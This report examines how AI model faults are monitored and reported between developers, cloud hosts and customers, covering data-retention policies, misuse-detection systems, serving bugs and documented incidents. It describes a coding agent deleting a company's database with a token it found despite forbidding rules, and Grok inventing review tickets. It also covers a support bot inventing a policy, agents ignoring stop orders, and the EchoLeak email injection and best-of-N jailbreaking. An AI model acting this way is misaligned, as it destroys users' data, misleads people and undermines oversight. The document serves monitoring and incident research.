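Until June 2026, Anthropic's business customers could get zero data retention (ZDR) for any of its models. On 9 June, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These were the first of its "Covered Models", its term for models whose capabilities create a higher risk of misuse. The rule affected businesses with ZDR arrangements. Anthropic already kept exchanges on its consumer plans.

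Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will succeed. A system that checks each request and then discards it could miss the pattern. Staff could not read the stored exchanges by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log recorded each time they did.

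Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes an Anthropic report that predicted the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many businesses accepted the security argument but still struggled to use the models. If Anthropic held their data, they would have to tell their own customers and change their contracts. Many also had strict rules about who could see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to review any alerts.

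On 19 August, OpenAI presented an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which checks related interactions together while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer held. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the kind of case OpenAI had in mind, in which several exchanges each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI, for example to appeal against an account restriction.

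Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's June policy. But Anthropic was already working on a similar system. According to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, a member of Anthropic's technical staff appeared to confirm this in a post on X a day after OpenAI's announcement.

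Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Customers can store their exchanges in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the customer has to find people to review them. It also notes that Anthropic did not say how far back the software scans, which makes it hard to judge whether an attacker could escape detection by spreading the steps of an attack over time.

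EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" containing details such as the category of harm and the reference numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no text from them. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Metz adds that Anthropic receives its own alert but cannot open the related data.

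| Arrangement | Who holds the exchanges | Who gets the alert | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention, from June | Anthropic, or the host on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform | Anthropic, where it holds the data | The content of flagged exchanges, if a reviewer opens them |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, from August | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer in full, OpenAI in brief | The category and severity of the risk |
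| Anthropic's EFS, from September | The customer | The customer in full, Anthropic in brief | Details about the alert, and whatever the customer reports back |

Customers who qualify can now use both of the newer systems. OpenAI lists Private Safety Processing as an option for ZDR customers that set up their own storage. EFS is available through Anthropic's platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with Microsoft to follow, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the host runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. It is unclear how much Anthropic learns from an alert on those services.

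Anthropic's current flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, became a Covered Model on 9 November, so 30-day retention applies unless the customer qualifies for one of two alternatives. One is EFS. The other, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, is a temporary form of ZDR for customers to use until they move to EFS. This temporary ZDR covers a customer's own internal applications, so a bank could use it for an assistant that serves its employees. The software firm in the hiring example, which sells its assistant to other businesses, would need a separate agreement with Anthropic to offer them the same terms.

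OpenAI generally sets its terms by service instead of by model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* lists the new models as available through the Responses API, so that service's terms should apply to them. Under those terms, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default and offers zero data retention (ZDR) to approved customers. The August announcement called ZDR "a clear promise", but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models from particular customers if it notifies them in writing. It can then store those customers' content in encrypted form, which human reviewers can't read unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep flagged content that its staff may read.

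OpenAI may also give up more of its access to prompts and responses. According to Metz, it is testing "private inference", which would hide both from OpenAI even while its models process them.

### What full records would reveal

Suppose every customer had accepted Anthropic's June terms and Anthropic kept every exchange for 30 days. In an invented example, a city council uses a Claude-based assistant to answer questions about housing benefit. The assistant tells a woman that she has too much in savings to claim it. Her savings are well under the limit, but she thanks the assistant and doesn't apply.

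Anthropic would probably never notice the mistake. It monitors for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen login details and agents that behave destructively, none of which appear in this conversation. Unless the conversation was flagged, staff would ordinarily have no access to it, and Anthropic would delete it after 30 days. The record also wouldn't show the harm, because the woman misses months of rent support after the conversation ends. Software that searched the conversation for signs of dissatisfaction would find none, because she said thank you.

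The records are more useful for agents, applications that let a model take actions such as running commands or editing files. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. Help Net Security mentions agents that exploit software flaws to break into internal databases. In such cases the log can contain both the instruction and the action that went beyond it, and software can look for the mismatch without knowing what happened later.

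Under the June policy, an approved reviewer at Anthropic could open a flagged exchange of this kind and read what led up to the break-in. Under EFS, Anthropic learns only the category of the alert, which is much less than an engineer would need to correct the model. It must wait for the customer to report the rest instead of searching its own records. That report is still more likely to arrive than the mattress complaint, because software has already flagged the problem and the security team knows where to send its findings. But a team that confirms a break-in and shuts down the agent has done its main job, and it may have little reason to help Anthropic understand why the model acted as it did.

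Developers also have many records from their own chatbots. Anthropic keeps exchanges on its consumer plans, and ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's consumer tiers, as The Next Web notes. If a model often gets housing benefit rules wrong, people who ask the chatbot directly may run into the same mistake, so a developer could discover some faults without records from business customers. It would be less likely to find faults that depend on an application provider's instructions or documents, such as the shop's table of return periods.

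### Searching for patterns without reading conversations

Staff cannot read millions of exchanges one by one, so any broad search for wrong answers would have to be largely automatic. Anthropic's Clio tool uses a Claude model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group. An analyst might see how many people asked about returning goods, without seeing any individual chat. This can reveal an unexpected use or a sudden rise in questions about one topic, but it doesn't show whether the answers were right. Clio also leaves out groups with too few users, to avoid exposing individuals, and this could hide a rare fault.

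The developer could add a second program to check the answers. Sometimes the exchange contains everything this program needs. In the hiring example, it could compare the summary with the CV. In the shop example, it could compare the assistant's answer with the shop's policy if the software had included the policy in the prompt. For the housing benefit question, it would need a reliable copy of the current rules, because the conversation might contain only the wrong answer.

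Even a good checker would struggle with rare mistakes. Take the earlier example of a mistake that occurs 100 times in 10 million answers, and suppose that the checker catches 90% of these mistakes but also flags 1% of correct answers:

- Real mistakes flagged: 0.9 × 100 = 90.
- Correct answers flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000.

Only about one in 1,100 flagged answers would contain a real mistake, so an engineer who opened them at random would probably give up before finding one.

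Grouping similar exchanges could solve this if the mistakes happen to fall in the same group. Suppose the tool groups 5,000 answers about tables with the same unusual layout, and all 100 mistakes are among them. The checker would wrongly flag about 50 answers in a normal group of that size, but it would flag about 139 in this one, giving an analyst good reason to look closer.

If the tool instead placed the same mistakes in a broad group of 500,000 questions about returns, the checker would raise about 5,089 flags where an analyst would expect 5,000. Counts of that size typically vary by about 70 through chance, so the extra 89 would not stand out. This calculation also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, but a checker would probably make more errors on difficult topics, which would give analysts many suspicious groups with nothing wrong in them.

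This kind of search is still possible when customers store the data. Private Safety Processing and EFS already run software over content that the developer's staff cannot read, and send back a short description of what it finds. A similar program could look for misread tables and return only a count. But customers would have to agree to it, because EFS currently allows the use of their data only for safety monitoring. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic cannot use that data to train models or to improve the classifiers that scan it.

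## Can a failure be traced to the model?

A complaint can pass through every company in the chain and still be useless to the developer. Suppose the software firm in the hiring example tells the developer that its model summarized a CV and changed eight years of experience to eight months. An engineer gives the model the same CV and gets "eight years". The model may make the mistake only sometimes, or something else may have caused it. The engineer can't tell which from the CV alone, because the model that wrote the summary also received the firm's instructions and ran on another company's servers.

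### Nine possible causes

The table gives an invented explanation of the wrong summary for each part of the system.

| Possible cause | How it could produce "eight months" | Who holds the evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It confuses dates in two-column CVs | Developer | Send the same full prompt to the model many times |
| Model version | An update made it worse at reading dates | Developer or host | Send the prompt to the old and new versions |
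| Host's serving software | A bug corrupts some answers | Host | Send the prompt through another host |
| System prompt | It says to count only the current job | Software firm, perhaps also the employer | Remove the instruction |
| Retrieved documents | The software fetches another applicant's CV | Software firm | Read what it fetched |
| Tools | The PDF converter drops a line | Software firm or its supplier | Compare the converted text with the CV |
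| Filters | A privacy filter deletes dates that reveal age | Whoever runs the filter | Compare the text before and after filtering |
| Memory | Notes on the previous applicant carry over | Software firm | Repeat the request in a new session |
| User's input | The CV says "eight years" but gives dates eight months apart | Applicant and employer | Read the CV |

The software firm can run most of these tests itself. The easiest is to read the exact text that reached the model. If that text contains "eight months", the model summarised it correctly and the developer has nothing to fix. The employer, which receives the complaint, can do little more than compare the CV with the summary.

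The other tests are harder because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it makes this mistake one time in ten on this exact prompt. Ten repeats would all be correct about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and the firm would need 29 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. One wrong answer from one host and one right answer from another are therefore weak evidence that the hosts differ. The firm must also have saved the whole prompt, because if it has edited its instructions since the rejection, a test with the new ones would be testing a different system.

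### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Even the developer can struggle to find the cause when it runs the servers itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. All three were in the software and servers that ran the models:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which took until 18 September to reach every platform.
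- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in computer code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Faulty word selection.** New code in late August exposed a hidden bug in the software that picks each next word, which could drop the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the bug.

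How often customers met these bugs depended on where they bought access:

| Platform | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Other two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Present |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | Absent |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Absent |

Anthropic did not say which platform the 0.8% and 16% figures covered, but it gave the two cloud figures separately. If the 0.8% and 16% figures refer to its own service, misrouting at its worst was about 90 times as common there as on Bedrock. A software firm that used Bedrock could have tried to reproduce a problem reported by an Anthropic customer and found nothing wrong.

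The misrouting also affected users of the same platform unevenly, because a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have the next request sent there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Others saw no change, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints began in early August but at first looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations were too noisy to reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's routine traffic change. The word-selection bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt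 could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by keeping engineers from exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. To protect users, Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at conversations, particularly those not sent in as feedback. A complaint with the conversation attached can therefore give engineers evidence they could not easily get otherwise. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on its live systems and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, since their examples had helped it isolate the bugs.

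### The same model on different hosts

A developer that publishes its model's weights may get complaints about servers it does not run. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, often received reports of odd test scores after it released Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these to incorrect settings for how the model chooses its words. But when Moonshot tested various hosts, it also found widespread differences between their results and its own.

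Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that customers had no easy way to check for such differences, so the company published a test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the answers with those from the official service. The test focuses on tool calls, which are structured requests from a model for other software to do something, such as search a database. A call can fail because the model makes it at the wrong time or because its format is invalid.

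vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's results using vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models. Each run sent about 4,000 requests:

| Where Kimi K2 ran | Tool calls attempted | Invalid calls | Successful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| vLLM at first | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM after repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

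The post elsewhere gives slightly different figures for the last run, with 971 successful calls and 316 invalid ones.

To find the cause, the engineer assembled the full prompt by hand and sent it to the model without vLLM's automatic formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in the formatting. vLLM had left out the marker that prompts Kimi K2 to begin its answer. It also turned empty messages into stray text and rejected some usable tool calls because their labels had a slightly unusual format. Moonshot and the engineer then worked on fixing both the model's published files and vLLM.

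Many of the remaining errors came from the model itself, which sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service has an extra component that prevents such calls, so its customers never see them. If a vLLM user reported this fault and Moonshot tried the same prompt on its own service, the model would appear to be fine unless engineers first turned off that component.

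Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi, so it benefits if they look unreliable. But independent tests have found similar gaps. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a chart from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that compares 11 hosts. Eight scored 93.3%, while Google scored 83.3% and Amazon 80.0%. Two of the eight had improved since an earlier version of the chart.

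Running such tests for every complaint would be impractical for a small company. Moonshot's full set takes about 15 hours on two servers, each with eight specialised chips. A host could run it after each software update and share the results with its customers.

### Finding out which model answered

A report can also identify the wrong model. Some application providers buy access through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which sends each request to one of several hosts. The application provider chooses a model by name but cannot see what the host runs.

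*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by asking them for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but each also tends to repeat some distinctive ones, such as "petrichor" where others say "lavender". Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then calculated which model was most likely to have produced a new set of answers. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

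Parikh then tested 96 combinations of host and model on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was probably the right model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained. In the fourth, the host advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4. The model's output twice identified it as Gemma 4, and the host's bills supported this. Hosts charge by the token, a short piece of text, and different models divide the same message into different numbers of tokens. For three test messages, the host charged for exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would use, which was more than Llama would use.

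When Parikh reported this, the host replied that it was serving Meta's official version. The listing had disappeared by 20 October. On the day of the test, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick that let OpenRouter choose the host had Gemma's token counts. A software firm using this service could have sent Meta a careful report about a mistake that Google's model had made.

Such substitution seems uncommon among openly listed hosts but may be much more common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three services that resold access to well-known models without disclosing where they got it. Eleven of the 24 model offerings the researchers checked failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers chose popular resellers and caution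 against applying their results to the 14 others they found.

Some hosts run the right model but store its weights less precisely to save memory, which can change its answers. *KBF* (2026) compared five hosts of the open-weight model GLM-4.7 with a full-precision version and could distinguish three of the hosts from that version. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same model also differ in how much text they accept, which could matter for a long CV. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that can detect even small changes in a host's settings, but the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

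Finally, the prompt may include added instructions that the customer can't see. When Parikh asked Grok 4.7 a one-line question, OpenRouter charged for 1,247 input tokens, while the same question to GPT-4o used 12. The number of extra tokens was the same for every message, which suggests a fixed block of added text. Parikh couldn't see the text or tell whether OpenRouter or Grok's developer had added it. A software firm in this position could send the developer every instruction it wrote and still leave out most of the prompt.

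### What an investigator needs

Investigations become harder when the application is an agent, because the cause may be something it read or did several steps earlier. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators would need. They recommend putting some of it in the incident report and keeping the more sensitive material in case investigators ask for it:

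| Kind of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The relevant parts, without sensitive details | Everything that entered and left the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | The exact model and system version, links to public documents, and harmless settings | Records of training, testing and later changes |
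| Tools | What each tool is, its version and what it lets the agent do | Each action the agent attempted, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how companies built the agent, such as its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a misleading web page. "Cognitive errors" are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks like a person. One incident can involve all three, and each may need a different fix.

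Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. The published accounts explained the attack, but the researchers could not tell from them whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. They wanted to see the model's written reasoning, although they warn that such reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

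Some evidence is unavailable to both the developer and the application provider. A user may be the only person who knows which accounts they let the agent use or how they set up their browser. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to share such details voluntarily, as many programs do after a crash. They also accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention (ZDR).

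### When no single part is at fault

Even complete records may not identify one faulty part if several parts together caused the failure. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to study whole systems. Most auditors now test either the model alone or the finished application without examining its parts. Testing the application this way reveals a bad result without explaining it.

One example is a chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software classifies this as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. A passing complaint about stress leads to a formal report to the workplace. Each part might pass its own test. Replacing the language model would change the wording of the reply but probably not prevent the report.

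The same could happen to the job applicant. The PDF converter might put the dates in a separate column, and the software firm's instructions might tell the model to use the first length of time on the page. Either one alone normally causes no problem, but together they would make the model mistake "eight months" from an old training course for her total experience. Removing either one would fix the summary, so each company could reasonably blame the other.

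The number of tests needed to check for such combinations grows quickly. With nine parts, changing one part at a time takes nine tests, changing every possible pair takes 36, and testing every combination of changed and unchanged parts takes 2^9 = 512, before any repeats to allow for chance. The companies would also have to give each other access to parts they normally keep private. Neumann and Singh propose this as a direction for research and don't offer a finished method.

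Companies could instead keep their parts private and explain to each other how those parts behave. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this would work for a hiring tool built from several companies' models. Each explanation is a set of numbers estimating how much a small change in each fact about an applicant would change the result. Each company calculates these numbers for its own model and passes them on. The next company combines them with its own, and the employer receives the final numbers.

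Every company's estimate contains some error, and combining the estimates can multiply it. For a single line of d models, the researchers proved an upper limit on the expected error (measured as a squared distance):

final error ≤ C^(d−1) × first error + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

Here the first error is the error in the explanation at the start of the chain, and C and K are constants that depend on the models and the quality of the estimates. If C is 2 and the chain has five models, the limit is 16 times the first error plus 15K. The researchers also showed that the error can reach this limit, so a long chain can produce a very misleading explanation even when each company makes only small errors.

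They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data and compared the passed-along explanations with ones calculated with access to the whole chain. The two agreed less as the chain grew longer or each model relied on more suppliers. Applicants who followed the passed-along explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

These models were simple and the explanations were numerical estimates, so the results don't show how quickly written fault reports become inaccurate. But written reports can have a similar problem. If the employer tells the software firm that "the AI got her experience wrong", and the firm tells the developer that "the model is bad at CVs", each has passed on its own interpretation and left out the evidence. Forwarding the original prompt and answer would be better.

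### The minimum contents of a useful report

A developer needs at least seven pieces of information to start investigating:

- **Model and version.** The exact version name is necessary because a brand such as "Claude" covers many models.
- **Access route.** The report should say whether the request went through the developer's own service, a cloud host or a marketplace, and which host answered if the firm knows.
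- **Time.** Engineers can then check whether the failure followed a change to the model or servers, such as Anthropic's traffic change on 29 August.
- **Request identifier.** This is the reference number that lets the developer or host find the exchange, if either still has it.
- **Surrounding instructions.** These include the system prompt, settings, retrieved documents and tool results that reached the model along with the user's text.
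- **Output.** The report should contain the model's exact words, the correct answer, and how often the mistake returned when the firm repeated the request.
- **Consequence.** Knowing the harm, such as the applicant's rejection, helps the developer decide how urgently to act.

The software firm could supply everything except the consequence, which it would have to get from the employer.

The firm could send a fictional CV with the same layout and dates instead of hers. If it produces the same mistake, the developer can repeat the test without any personal data. If it doesn't, something else in the original CV may matter, and the firm would need the employer's permission to share that CV.

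## What do known cases show about warnings passing between the parties?

Companies rarely publish the fault reports they send each other, so research on how warnings pass between them has to start with public failures. In the four cases below, the published accounts show only one model developer taking action, after a consumer group publicised the problem.

| Case | Who noticed | Whom they told | How the model developer learned | What the developer did |
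|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy's teddy bear, November 2025 | A consumer group's testers | The public, in a report | Probably from the report | Suspended the toymaker within days |
| My Baby Bunny, November 2026 | A BBC reporter | The seller and possible makers | Unknown, and no model named | Unknown |
| Cursor's support bot, April 2025 | Users noticed a login problem, and the company recognised the bot's false answer | Customer support, then Reddit and Hacker News | Unknown, and no model named | Unknown |
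| PocketOS's database, April 2026 | The company's founder | Readers of X | Unknown | Unknown |

### Two talking toys

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk to children. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer group, published a test of toys for children aged 3 to 12. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* reports that Kumma explained how to light a match and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. That week, OpenAI told PIRG by email that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. PIRG announced the suspension on 14 November, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025).

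Landymore does not say whether PIRG contacted OpenAI before publishing, or whether OpenAI had already noticed anything. If FoloToy used OpenAI's ordinary terms, OpenAI would have held about a month of the bear's conversations. The timing suggests OpenAI acted on PIRG's report rather than on those logs.

FoloToy stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit. Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*, reports that the company put Kumma back on sale on 28 November, two weeks after PIRG announced the suspension. Accounts differ on which model the bear then used. AFP reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But in La Teja's *Juguetes con inteligencia artificial bajo la lupa*, FoloToy's chief executive says the company moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, both OpenAI models.

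Both may have been true at different times. If FoloToy switched to another developer's model, that developer would have had no record of what went wrong with the old model. If the bear used GPT-5, FoloToy had regained access to OpenAI's models, and none of these accounts explains how.

The warning reached the toymaker in a form it could use. FoloToy's chief executive complained that PIRG had used words a child wouldn't say, but told AFP that the company had added a much larger vocabulary to its filters as a result. None of the accounts mentions OpenAI changing GPT-4o. OpenAI treated the case as a customer breaking its rules, which include a ban on using its services to endanger or sexualise children.

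Suspending a customer can protect children quickly, but it may also discourage other customers from reporting faults. A toymaker that found the same fault in its own tests might reasonably fear losing access to the model if it told OpenAI, and could tighten its filters without reporting the fault.

In the other toy case, the BBC could not find the manufacturer. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a £75 plush toy for children as young as three, sold online in Britain as My Baby Bunny. A reporter asked it how babies are made and then what "sexual" meant. The toy apparently misheard her, replied as though she had talked about killing, and told her to call the emergency services.

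The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several companies that might have made it, but could not identify the maker. Nobody could therefore say whether the fault lay in the speech recognition, the model or something else. PIRG knew the maker and model of its bear, which made it easy for OpenAI to find the right customer account. A parent would have had even less chance than the BBC of getting a complaint about My Baby Bunny to the model's developer.

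### A support bot at Cursor

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching computers logged them out. When one of them emailed customer support, an AI bot named "Sam" incorrectly replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription, as a security measure.

The user had reported a real fault to the right company, but Sam, the support bot, wrongly described it as a policy. The user did not suspect that Sam was a bot, according to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). Other programmers read about the reply on Reddit and took it as official confirmation of a new restriction. Some cancelled their subscriptions.

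A co-founder, Michael Truell, then wrote on Reddit that the policy did not exist and that a support bot had given a wrong answer. He said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) places the first post and the apology in the same week. The forum's moderators deleted the user's original message, so part of the evidence is missing.

Customers couldn't have known that the answer from Cursor's support bot was false, because only the company knew its policy. The staff who could have spotted the mistake had left the first reply to the bot. If the user had accepted that reply and bought a second subscription, Cursor's support records might have shown a closed ticket and a satisfied customer.

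Goldman doesn't name the model behind Sam or say whether Anysphere told the model's developer about the failure. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* names Anysphere and Cursor but not the model, so a developer searching such summaries for its model's name would miss the case. Anysphere may have had little reason to tell the developer, since it could correct the bot itself.

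### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X on 25 April that this coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups the day before. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) gives Crane's account of what happened:

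- The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume.
- It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete storage.
- Railway, the company that hosted the database, carried out the command without asking for confirmation. It kept the backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too.

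The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental companies had no booking records and had to reconstruct them from payment logs, calendars and emails. PocketOS had an older full backup, but it was missing the last three months.

Crane blamed several safeguards. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited this kind of action but failed to stop it, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Each company could point to a mistake by another. Anthropic trained the model, Anysphere built the agent around it, Railway ran the command, and PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Crane had a reason to stress his suppliers' mistakes more than his own company's.

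Crane's post had 6 million views by 28 April, so someone at Anthropic very likely saw it. But neither NDTV nor HotHardware reports that PocketOS contacted Anthropic, or that Anthropic investigated or responded. A post on X lacks most of what an engineer would need to investigate, such as the full prompt and the request identifiers.

PocketOS could name the model because its own engineers were using it. A customer who arrived to collect a rental car and found no booking would have had no reason to connect the problem to Claude.

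### Searching public posts for failures

Crane's post was one of many. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched systematically for such posts. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. They also counted related behaviour that wasn't covert, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop.

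The researchers collected posts from X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence on a scale up to 9. The researchers treated posts that scored at least 5 as credible and merged those that described the same event.

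| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, meaning the evidence was clear but had some weakness, such as an incomplete transcript or doubts about the source. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer who maintained a popular software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him.

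The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. More misbehaviour could explain the difference, but so could wider use of agents or people posting good evidence more often. An unsigned summary, 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives a later count of 306 for July 2026. If that figure is right and the method didn't change, July was about level with the last month of the study.

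The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. But agreement about what a post appears to show doesn't prove the post is genuine, because people can fake screenshots or leave out the instructions that caused the behaviour. The step that merged duplicates could also have combined separate events or left one event counted twice.

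The count of 698 excludes mundane errors, and the researchers told the model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors too. An assistant that misread a returns policy would therefore not be counted, however many shoppers posted about it.

For months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user that human teams were reviewing the user's suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. Its replies included ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours. Grok eventually admitted that it had made these up. A user who believes a report is being reviewed would have little reason to look for another way to report the problem.

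Public posts can sometimes get a fault repaired. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an earlier case involving Replit, which sells a coding agent. Users first heard about it on X, and the attention forced Replit to update its agent. Replit was the application provider, so the case doesn't show whether the model's developer learned anything.

Incident databases collect public cases too, often from news reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that this favours events that are new, emotional or deadly, and that a report can take months to enter a database. The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of failures. For example, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry covering the study's nearly 700 cases, with a summary written by AI.

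Companies' own disclosures have a different bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes about its new models. Another three come from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's number may be larger only because it published more. METR warns that companies could have withheld or failed to detect much more severe incidents.

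### Why public cases can't measure private reporting

None of these collections can show how often private reporting works. If a software firm tells a developer about a fault and the developer fixes it, neither has much reason to publicise it. Most failures that become public are ones that nobody reported privately, or that someone reported without getting a satisfactory answer.

Suppose N failures occur, and private reports resolve a share r of them. If a share q of the others become public, the number of public cases is:

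public cases = N × (1 − r) × q

With 1,000 failures, very different systems can produce the same count:

- If private reports resolve 90% of failures and 5% of the remaining 100 become public, there are five public cases.
- If private reports resolve only 50% and 1% of the remaining 500 become public, there are also five.

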